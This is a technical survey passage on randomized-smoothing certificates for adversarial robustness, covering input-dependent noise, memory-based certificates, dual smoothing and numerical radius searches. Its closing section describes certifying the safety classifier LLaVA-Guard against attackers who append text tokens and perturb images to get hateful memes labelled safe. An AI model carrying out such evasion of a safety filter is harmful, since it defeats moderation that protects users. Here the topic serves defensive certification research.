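The certified region is a cylinder with radius R in the retained directions. It is unbounded in the other directions, because the classifier never receives the part of the perturbation that lies along them. A defender can use one matrix multiplication to check whether a given perturbation is in the region.

The table below shows the results with 450 of 3,072 directions on CIFAR-10 and 150 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The last column converts each median volume into the radius of an L2 ball of that volume.

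| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Median volume | Equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 87.4% | 10^−3881 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, projected | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 1.24 |
| SVHN, ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10^−4280 | 0.54 |
| SVHN, ANCER | 91.2% | 10^−4031 | 0.65 |
| SVHN, projected | 91.4% | 10^−1578 | 4.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude over ordinary smoothing amounts to a factor of 2.5 in equivalent radius. This gain does not help against an unrestricted L2 attacker, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation into the 450 retained directions. The guaranteed L2 radius is R, which Pfrommer and colleagues found to be similar to that of ordinary smoothing.

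It is also hard to tell from the projected volumes how one-sided the votes were. The exact volume inside the range of valid images is too hard to compute, so Pfrommer and colleagues use a lower bound. A larger R widens the cylinder but reduces the length they can guarantee will fit inside the range. They therefore replace R with a smaller value whenever that improves the bound. On CIFAR-10 this value never exceeds 0.073, so an image gets the same volume with R = 0.1 as with R = 0.4.

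Protection in the discarded directions is still useful, because ordinary networks are vulnerable there. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unsmoothed network using only the directions that account for the last 1% of the variance on CIFAR-10 or the last 5% on SVHN. The attack needed about four times the L-infinity budget of an unrestricted attack to succeed as often, but it was far more effective than random noise of the same size. People could still easily recognise the altered images.

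In this design, the network still classifies a full-size image for every vote, so projection doesn't reduce computation, although *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) suggests that it can.

Stretched noise appears to help when images vary little in some directions and the defender expects attacks along those directions. In photographs, single pixels are seldom such directions, because almost any pixel can be light or dark. UCAN's learned pattern showed no consistently important area on ImageNet, but it reached proxy radii of up to 6 on MNIST, where the digits sit inside a black border. The directions in which photographs barely vary are mostly fine patterns spread over many pixels, so noise has to be rotated to exploit them. Principal components provide such a rotation with one matrix for the whole dataset, which avoids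 storing a separate matrix for each image.

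## 2021–2025: noise that depends on the input

The largest gains from stretched noise came from choosing the noise separately for each image. Most work on this idea uses a simpler version, ordinary Gaussian noise with a different σ for each image. Varying σ is attractive because no single σ suits every image, but a certificate computed for one σ may be invalid if an attacker can change σ by changing the image.

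### Why σ should vary

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy, and the best compromise differs between images. An image far from any decision boundary keeps a nearly unanimous vote under heavy noise. A large radius also requires heavy noise, because sampling limits the radius to a fixed multiple of σ. An image close to a boundary may lose its correct majority under the same noise. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, note that heavy noise also affects classes unequally. They cite CIFAR-10 measurements in which accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.

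Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, proposed choosing σ separately for each image to maximize its certified radius. The method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts σ by gradient ascent on the Gaussian radius formula. The defender then certifies the image as usual with the resulting σ.

### A prediction that changes inside its certified radius

The Gaussian certificate at x relies on the defender using the same σ at every nearby input. If the defender chooses σ separately for each image, an attacked image x′ can get a different σ from x. The certificate at x then doesn't cover the prediction at x′, because it was computed for a classifier that uses x's σ everywhere.

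Súkeník and colleagues construct an example in the plane where the base classifier returns "inside" for points within distance 1 of the origin and "outside" everywhere else. At the input (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing as σ grows, because the disc is so small that noisy copies rarely land in it. With σ = 20, 99.995% of noisy copies land outside the disc, and the formula gives a radius of 77.

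That radius covers the origin, which is 50 away, but a search that starts from σ = 0.25 at the origin moves towards even smaller values. At σ = 0.25, 99.97% of noisy copies stay in the disc, so the prediction is "inside". If σ were 20 at the origin as well, only 0.1% of noisy copies would land in the disc, and the prediction would be "outside", as certified.

The example also shows a weakness in the search. If the search starts at the origin with a σ so large that the smoothed classifier already predicts "outside", it increases σ further and returns the wrong class with a huge radius.

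### The worst region becomes a ball

Súkeník and colleagues worked out the exact certificate for two inputs with different noise levels. Let the noise level be σ at x and σ′ at x + v. The likelihood ratio at z, measured from x, is

(σ/σ′)^d · exp( ‖z‖₂²/(2σ²) − ‖z − v‖₂²/(2σ′²) ).

When σ and σ′ are equal, the squared terms in z cancel and the worst region is a half-space. When they differ, a squared term remains and the boundary is a sphere. If σ′ is smaller than σ, the worst region is a ball whose centre lies beyond the attacked input, at

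x + v · σ²/(σ² − σ′²).

With σ′ = 0.95σ, this centre is 10.3 times as far from x as the attacked input. If σ′ is larger than σ, the worst region is everything outside a ball centred on the opposite side of x from the attacked input.

The probability of a ball under Gaussian noise has no simple formula, but standard software can compute it. The squared distance from a noisy copy to the ball's centre, divided by the noise variance, follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, because it is a sum of d squared normal variables whose means may be nonzero. The defender chooses the size of the ball so that the worst region has probability 1 − ρ at x, then computes the region's probability at x + v. The prediction is safe at x + v if this probability is below 1/2.

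For a given ρ and σ at x, letting the noise vary elsewhere cannot increase the radius beyond σΦ⁻¹(ρ). The classifier could still assign the half-space from the ordinary proof to the other classes. Once the attacked input crosses the boundary of that half-space, more than half of the noise around it falls inside, whatever σ′ is. Any benefit of varying σ must therefore come from a better choice of σ at x.

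### Why σ can hardly change in high dimension

In high dimension, a base classifier can distinguish two noise levels by the length of the noise vector alone. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the mean squared noise per coordinate has a standard deviation of 2.6% of its expected value. Lowering σ by 5% lowers that expected value by about 10%, or nearly four standard deviations, so the two noise distributions barely overlap.

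Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the base classifier returns another class on the 10% of noisy copies closest to x. If σ falls by 5%, 99.7% of noisy copies lie within the distance that previously held only 10%, so the prediction changes even though x has not moved.

Súkeník and colleagues prove a limit on how far σ can fall between x and the attacked input. If it falls by more than the following amounts, no certificate is possible at any distance:

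| ρ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 9.2% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

These limits are slightly too loose because the proof uses an approximate bound on the tail of the distribution. An exact calculation for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.9 gives 1.6% instead of 2.7%. The limits also tighten with distance. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.999, fixed noise certifies a radius of 1.55 on CIFAR-10. To certify a radius of 1 with varying noise, the defender must guarantee that σ falls by no more than about 3% anywhere within that distance.

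A gradient search with random samples gives no such guarantee. Súkeník and colleagues therefore consider the certificates from the original version of Alfarra and colleagues' method invalid, along with those from similar methods.

### Noise that varies slowly

A defender can still get a valid certificate by limiting how fast σ changes. Súkeník and colleagues let log σ change by at most a fixed amount per unit of L2 distance. If that amount is 0.01, then σ at any point within distance R of the image is between e^(−0.01R) and e^(0.01R) times its value at the image. They prove that the defender only needs to check these two extremes at each distance, since a noise level closer to the original is never worse. The certified radius is the largest R for which both extremes keep the probability of the other classes below 1/2.

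This rate allows σ to vary only a little between inputs. No two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55 apart, so at a rate of 0.01 the largest σ can be at most 1.7 times the smallest.

Their noise function uses D(x), the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images:

σ(x) = σ_b exp( 0.01 · (D(x) − m) ),

where σ_b is a base level and m is a constant, set to 5 for CIFAR-10. They reason that an image far from all others is probably also far from a decision boundary. The function is deterministic and provably respects the rate.

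On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, varying the noise gave better certified accuracy than fixed noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mostly by extending the largest radii. At a base level of 0.5, it generally did worse. Larger noise allows larger radii, and the noise level can change more over the longer distance. Ordinary accuracy did not change significantly: on CIFAR-10 at a base level of 0.25, it was 78.0% with varying noise and 79.2% with fixed noise. The differences in accuracy between classes also stayed about the same.

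Certification took at most a third longer than usual on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, numerical instability in the chi-squared calculations made the method unusable.

Súkeník and colleagues got clearer gains on artificial data designed to suit their noise function. In 18 dimensions, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6%, and certified radii also grew. In 400 dimensions, where they had to cut the rate to 0.005, accuracy was 62.3% with either kind of noise. They suggest that the function works less well on photographs because the L2 distance between two images is a poor measure of how similar their contents are.

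### Storing certified regions

Alfarra and colleagues later acknowledged the soundness problem and added a memory to their method. The system stores every input it has certified, together with the prediction and the certified region. It then compares each new input with the stored regions that have a different prediction:

- If the new input lies inside such a region, the system returns the stored prediction and shrinks the new region to fit inside the old one.
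- If the new input lies outside but its region overlaps a stored one, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

A 2021 method by Wang and colleagues is similar, but it stores a noise level for each region and uses that level for every later input in it. *ANCER* adapts the memory to ellipsoidal regions. Finding the largest ellipsoid inside another is difficult, so *ANCER* abstains when a new input lies inside a stored region with a different prediction.

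The memory guarantees that no two certified regions with different predictions overlap. This protects an image only if the system has certified the clean version first. If the attacked version arrives first, the memory contains nothing relevant, and the system may store a wrong prediction for a region around the attacked image. The clean image may then fall inside that region and get the same wrong class.

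Súkeník and colleagues object that an attacker could exploit the order of the queries, that a face-recognition camera would lose its guarantees whenever it restarted, and that two phones with the same classifier would have to synchronise their memories. The comparison with stored regions also takes longer as the memory grows, so *ANCER* recommends the method for offline use.

Their most damaging objection is that the memory makes the Gaussian formula irrelevant. Any radius is valid under this definition as long as the regions don't collide, and CIFAR-10 test images are far apart. They estimate that a defender could give each of the 10,000 test images a radius of 4 or 5 without a collision. Alfarra and colleagues report never observing a conflict in their experiments, but this mainly reflects the spacing of the test images and is not evidence that the certified radii would withstand an attack.

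The reported accuracies are high. *ANCER* compares the methods on networks trained with ordinary Gaussian noise:

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ | 51% | 41% | 110 s |
| σ chosen per image | 62% | 46% | 136 s |
| Stretched noise chosen per image | 77% | 62% | 147 s |

### Noise fixed at the clean image

In 2025, Hong and colleagues argued that UCAN needs no memory, because their proof applies the noise chosen for the clean image to every perturbed version of it.

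The proof is correct for a classifier whose noise stays fixed, but UCAN's prediction procedure generates new noise from whatever image it receives. To keep the original noise, the defender would need either the clean image, which would make classifying the attacked one unnecessary, or a reliable way to match each attacked image to stored noise.

In an extreme case, the generator could be an ordinary, fragile classifier whose offset replaces the image with a standard picture of the class it predicts. Given a clean photograph of a cat, the base classifier would then receive noisy copies of the standard cat, so the vote would be nearly unanimous and the certified radius close to the maximum. That certificate is valid as long as the offset stays fixed. But if a tiny perturbation made the generator classify the photograph as a dog, the base classifier would receive noisy copies of the standard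 dog, and the system would return "dog". The deployed system would therefore be as fragile as the generator.

UCAN limits the size of its offsets, so a real generator cannot go this far. But UCAN's certificate doesn't measure how much of the classification the generator does, and the 81% reported at L2 radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 may depend heavily on the generator. The objection does not apply to UCAN's preset and dataset-wide patterns, which are the same for every image.

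### Certifying the choice of σ

Dual smoothing, which Sun and colleagues introduced in December 2025, solves the problem by certifying the noise level σ as well as the class. It allows only a few levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and treats choosing among them as a classification problem.

1. A smoothed estimator with a fixed σ of 1 votes on which noise level to use. Its vote gives a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change.
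2. A second smoothed classifier predicts the class using the chosen level. Its vote gives the usual radius R_c.
3. The certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Within R_σ, every input gets the same σ, so the system behaves as an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed noise and the usual certificate applies. Sharing the permitted failure probability of 0.001 between the two votes barely reduces the radius. In one example with 100,000 samples, it fell from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

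This is consistent with the limits of Súkeník and colleagues, which concern changes in σ inside the certified region. Dual smoothing allows σ to jump from 0.25 to 1, but an image close to the jump gets a small R_σ. Since σ is constant throughout the region, the Neyman–Pearson proof would give the same radius. Sun and colleagues instead credit their own proof, which uses the smoothness of the vote, for avoiding the limits.

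Training the estimator requires the certified radius of each training image at every noise level. The estimator learns to favour levels with large radii, and an extra penalty encourages it to choose the same level for different noisy copies of an image. Computing the radii took 6 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and about 5,400 on ImageNet. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

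The ImageNet results include a comparison with multiscale smoothing, a method by Jeong and Shin that uses the largest noise level able to certify each image:

| L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

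Dual smoothing beats the multiscale method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but at every radius in the table one of the two fixed levels does better, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for dual smoothing and not for the fixed levels. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing certified 45% at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for σ = 0.25, but it beat σ = 1 at radius 2, by 6.7% to 4.9%.

A defender who knows which radius matters should therefore usually choose one σ for it. Dual smoothing is more useful to a defender who wants a single system with reasonable accuracy over a range of radii. It can also use a different base classifier for each noise level, because the proof doesn't require them to be the same. Sun and colleagues found that better specialised classifiers improved the combined system.

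### Splitting the noise between two stages

Lyu and colleagues' *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead returns to differential privacy. It divides a fixed noise budget between two stages, and the second stage can adapt to the results of the first. This works because differential privacy bounds the total information that several noisy measurements of the same data can reveal.

For Gaussian noise with levels σ₁ and σ₂, the two looks together give the same protection as a single look with level σ, where

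1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

To match a single look at σ = 0.5, for example, a defender could use σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.58. The second look is slightly noisier than that single look, but the first can help the system decide which parts of the image matter.

This can help against L-infinity attacks. Suppose the first stage selects a quarter of the pixels and the second stage receives only those. An attack that changes every pixel by r has an L2 length of r√d on the whole image but half that on the selected pixels. The second stage then needs half as much noise, 0.29 instead of 0.58, for the same protection. The limits on L-infinity radii for nearly tied votes still apply, because they cover noise that depends on the input.

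Selecting pixels gives no such advantage against L2 attacks, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation into the selected pixels. Sun and colleagues criticise the method for not extending to L2 and for adapting less flexibly to each image than their own method does. The method also has to run both stages for every vote.

### When the attacker submits only the perturbed image

An attacker normally submits only the perturbed image, so the system has to choose its noise from that image. The guarantees for slowly varying noise, dual smoothing and two-stage smoothing still hold, because their proofs cover any change the attack makes to the noise. Memory-based guarantees hold only if the same system has already certified the clean image, and UCAN's guarantee for noise generated per image does not hold.

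The highest accuracies, which UCAN and stretched noise with a memory achieved, therefore don't show how well a system would resist such an attacker.

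## 2022–2026: numerical certificates for noise without a formula

Most noise distributions have no formula for the radius. The lookup tables for spherical noise and the sampled dual of Zhang and colleagues help only when the noise has a convenient symmetry. For other noise, a defender can sample the likelihood ratio and search for the smallest perturbation that could overturn the vote. *UniCR* did this in 2022 for any continuous density and any Lp norm. Its radii are close to those given by the known formulas, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest such perturbation, and if it doesn't, the reported radius is too large.

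### The boundary conditions

Take all the other classes together, as before. A shift v lies on the border between safe and unsafe if some threshold κ satisfies

P₀(likelihood ratio ≤ κ) = ρ and P_v(likelihood ratio ≤ κ) = 1/2.

The worst base classifier keeps the predicted class wherever the ratio is at most κ. These equations mean that the predicted class gets the measured share ρ of the vote before the attack and exactly half afterwards. The shifts that satisfy both equations form a surface around the origin. The certified radius in any norm is the size of the smallest shift on this surface, so the same surface gives the L1, L2 and L-infinity radii.

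UniCR looks for that smallest shift in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on noisy copies and bound ρ as usual.
2. Choose a shift, draw noise vectors and compute the likelihood ratio at each. Set κ to the value that a share ρ of the ratios do not exceed.
3. Add the shift to the same noise vectors and count how many now have a ratio of at most κ. Lengthen the shift if the share is above 1/2 and shorten it if the share is below.
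4. Change the direction and repeat, keeping the smallest shift found.

Step 4 uses particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves a group of candidate shifts towards the best ones found so far. The swarm starts from single-coordinate shifts for L1 and L2 and from equal shifts of every coordinate for L-infinity. Certification takes less than 10 seconds per image.

### Agreement with known radii

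When plotted against ρ, the numerical radii nearly match the exact radii for Gaussian noise against L2 perturbations and Laplace noise against L1 perturbations. For heavy-tailed Pareto noise, they exceed the radius that Yang and colleagues proved, so *UniCR* concludes that the proved radius is not tight.

That may be right, but a search that missed the worst direction would produce the same gap. Apart from sampling error, each direction searched gives an upper limit on the radius, while a proof gives a lower limit. The search is therefore a useful check on a proof, because the defender knows the radius almost exactly if the two limits nearly meet. If they don't, only the proved value is safe to use.

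### Missing the worst direction

With Laplace noise and L2 attacks at ρ = 0.9, a shift in a single coordinate has to reach 1.61λ to tie the vote, but a shift spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image needs an L2 length of only about 1.28λ. A search that stayed on its starting axis would therefore report a radius 26% too large. Against the evenly spread shift, as with L-infinity attacks, Laplace noise behaves almost like Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ. When ρ is below about 0.72, the single-coordinate shift ties the vote at a shorter length, so the worst direction can depend on the vote even for one noise distribution.

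The swarm probably left the axis in the MNIST experiments. *UniCR* scores each noise by the area under its curve of certified accuracy against radius, and the L2 score for Laplace noise was 0.58 times the L1 score. If every vote were unanimous, the spread-out attack would give a ratio of 0.57, and a search stuck on the axis would give 1. The observed ratio is reassuring about Laplace noise, but the method is meant for noise whose worst direction nobody knows.

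### Errors in the threshold

The estimate of ρ has the usual Clopper–Pearson bound. For κ, the appendix of *UniCR* uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Under this inequality, the distribution of n samples differs from the true one by more than Δ somewhere with probability at most 2exp(−2nΔ²). *UniCR* sets Δ to 0.1 and reports that about 400 samples give a confidence close to 1.

However, the confidence is only that the error is at most ten percentage points, and the procedure never subtracts that error. At ρ = 0.9, the bound would allow κ to lie at the top of the true distribution, where the estimate gives no information about the radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that a certificate without a finite-sample correction for the class probabilities may overestimate the radius. The same is true of κ.

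A safe version would set κ at level ρ − Δ and require a shifted share above 1/2 + Δ. The table below shows the radii this would give for Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.9, where the exact radius is 1.28σ. The last two rows allow each sampled distribution to fail with probability 0.001.

| Margin Δ | Samples | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | as in the appendix | 0.59σ |
| 0.062 | 1,000 | 0.83σ |
| 0.006 | 100,000 | 1.23σ |

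The correction is small with enough samples, and these samples never go through the network. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, used a similar correction for classifiers that give the same answer when a point cloud rotates. They choose κ so that any sampling error lowers the certified vote, compute a lower confidence bound on the shifted vote, and make all the bounds hold simultaneously. In two dimensions the likelihood ratio depends on only four random numbers, so 100,000 samples take 0.59 seconds. They test one given perturbed input at a time, so they don't need to search over directions.

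Ties in the likelihood ratio can also cause errors. With uniform noise on a cube, the ratio is 1 throughout the overlap, so no κ splits the noise exactly at ρ. An ordinary quantile estimate returns κ = 1, and the search then stops when the overlap has shrunk to half the cube, at an L1 distance of λ for any ρ. At ρ = 0.6, the true radius is only 0.2λ. *UniCR* covers only continuous densities, which excludes the uniform density because it jumps at the edge of the cube, but a defender who ignored this condition would get a badly wrong certificate.

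### What UniCR guarantees

*UniCR* does not bound the error of the direction search. Its confidence analysis assumes that the search succeeds, and the paper acknowledges in its closing discussion that the method "may not strictly satisfy certified robustness all the time". It calls the remaining error negligible because the radii match known formulas and none of six types of attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded at the reported radii.

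The attacks are weak evidence that the certified radii are correct. Attacks by Cohen and colleagues showed that most smoothed predictions hold well beyond their certified radius, so a radius that was 20% too large could easily pass such a test.

### Tuning the noise

A numerical radius lets the defender optimise the noise itself. *UniCR* tunes densities proportional to exp(−|z/α|^β) in each coordinate, by grid search for a whole dataset or by hill climbing for each image.

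On MNIST, β = 2.25 scored best against L2 in the grid search, and *UniCR* concludes that Gaussian noise (β = 2) is not optimal. But the score rose by only 0.4%, on 1,000 test images. Any real gain would have to come from a higher ρ, because other noise cannot give a larger radius than the Gaussian at the same ρ. In high dimension, the effect of a thinly spread attack depends on the noise only through its Fisher information, which measures how easily a small shift can be detected, and the Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information for a given variance.

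Tuning for each image gave larger gains. The baselines are Laplace noise for L1 on CIFAR-10 and Gaussian noise elsewhere:

| Norm and radius | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, tuned | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 0.5 | 39.2% | 45.8% | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| L1, 1.0 | 17.2% | 22.4% | 45.6% | 49.6% |
| L2, 0.5 | 38.6% | 48.4% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| L2, 1.0 | 17.4% | 26.8% | 44.2% | 49.0% |
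| L2, 2.0 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.6% to 13.2%. For a network trained without noise, tuning also certified 46% of CIFAR-10 images at L2 radius 0.1, compared with 10% for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.35. That baseline is weak, because such a network would do better with a smaller σ.

These figures have the same weakness as other results for noise chosen from the clean image, and *UniCR* acknowledges that certification may be inaccurate if the input is already perturbed. Hill climbing also biases the estimated radius upward, because it keeps the noise with the largest estimate, which is partly due to chance. The defender should therefore re-estimate the radius with fresh samples.

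The estimates are noisy. On ImageNet, the largest fifth of the L2 radii averaged 2.36 after tuning, compared with 2.43 from the Gaussian formula, even though hill climbing started from the Gaussian and accepted only improvements. With 1,000 samples, a unanimous vote gives a bound of 0.993 on ρ, so only about seven of the sampled ratios lie above κ. An error of one standard deviation in that count changes the Gaussian radius from 2.46σ to about 2.3σ or 2.6σ.

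UCAN, from the same research group, mostly starts from proved formulas. Hong and colleagues note that it can also stretch radii computed numerically, but any error in the original radius would carry over to the stretched one.

### Ruling out a worse direction

The most practical way to get a sound numerical certificate is to prove which direction is worst and do the calculation for that direction. For Gaussian noise against L2, all directions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues used a reflection argument to find the worst shift for their own noise families, so they only had to bound the sampling error.

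Without such a proof, the defender has to bound what the search could have missed. One way is to test a grid of directions and prove that the vote cannot change much between neighbouring ones. This is feasible if the attack has two or three parameters, but in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a grid with a point within 0.5 of every unit vector needs more than 10⁹⁰⁰ points. A defender whose noise lacks the right symmetry is better off with a looser bound that covers all directions, such as one from the growth rate or an f-divergence.

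### Inputs with discrete and continuous parts

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify inputs such as an image with a text prompt. The attacker may change up to a given number of text tokens and perturb the image within an L2 budget r. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image and independently replaces some tokens at random.

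Since the two noises are independent, the likelihood ratio is the product of a text ratio w₁ and the usual Gaussian ratio. Let x₁ be the original text, x₁′ the attacked text and z₁ a noisy text. For each z₁, define

a(z₁) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(log κ − log w₁(z₁)).

The theorem has two steps. The defender finds the κ for which

Σ P(z₁ | x₁) Φ(a(z₁)) = ρ,

where the sum runs over all noisy texts. The lowest possible vote after the attack is then

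Σ P(z₁ | x₁′) Φ(a(z₁) − r/σ).

Exactly one κ solves the first equation, because the Gaussian factor varies continuously and breaks the ties that discrete noise produces. Delattre and colleagues also prove that the lowest vote never rises as r grows, so the defender only has to check the full image budget.

For the text, the defender can check every allowed attack or use noise whose effect depends only on how many tokens the attacker changes, such as replacing tokens uniformly at random. The remaining calculation finds κ by bisection and keeps the lower end of the final interval. The search for the radius does the same, so numerical error can only make the certificate smaller.

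Separate certificates for the two parts are not enough. Suppose the discrete part is one binary value from the earlier L0 example, where the noise flips each value with probability 0.2 and ρ = 0.9. The prediction survives either a flip by the attacker or a continuous shift of up to 1.28σ on its own. If the attacker does both, the radius for the continuous part falls to 0.32σ, because the flip already raises the other classes' probability to 0.4 and the shift only has to add the remaining 0.1.

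### Experiments on tables and memes

Delattre and colleagues first tested the method on census records with numerical and categorical fields. They certified over 30% of records at an L2 radius of 1.9 with no categorical changes allowed, but none beyond a radius of 0.75 with two allowed.

Their main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes in which the text and the image are each harmless alone but unsafe together. The attacker tries to get the "safe" label by appending tokens to the text and perturbing the image. On 100 examples where at least one method gave a useful certificate, the averages were:

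| Method | L2 radius for the image | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 with one appended token | 3.07 |

Larger joint attacks were harder to certify. With σ = 0.5, the method certified 38% of examples against three appended tokens and an image perturbation of 0.5, and almost none against five or more tokens. If the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average number of certified tokens fell to 0.33, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone.

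These radii are not comparable with those for a majority vote, because the filter returns "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of noisy copies get that label. This low threshold adds 3.9σ to the Gaussian radius at the same ρ, but it may also cause false alarms, since a harmless input with one "unsafe" vote in 10,000 would exceed it.

Certifying one example with 10,000 samples took about 500 seconds, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. The hybrid calculation took less than one second of that time, and running LLaVA-Guard took nearly all the rest.
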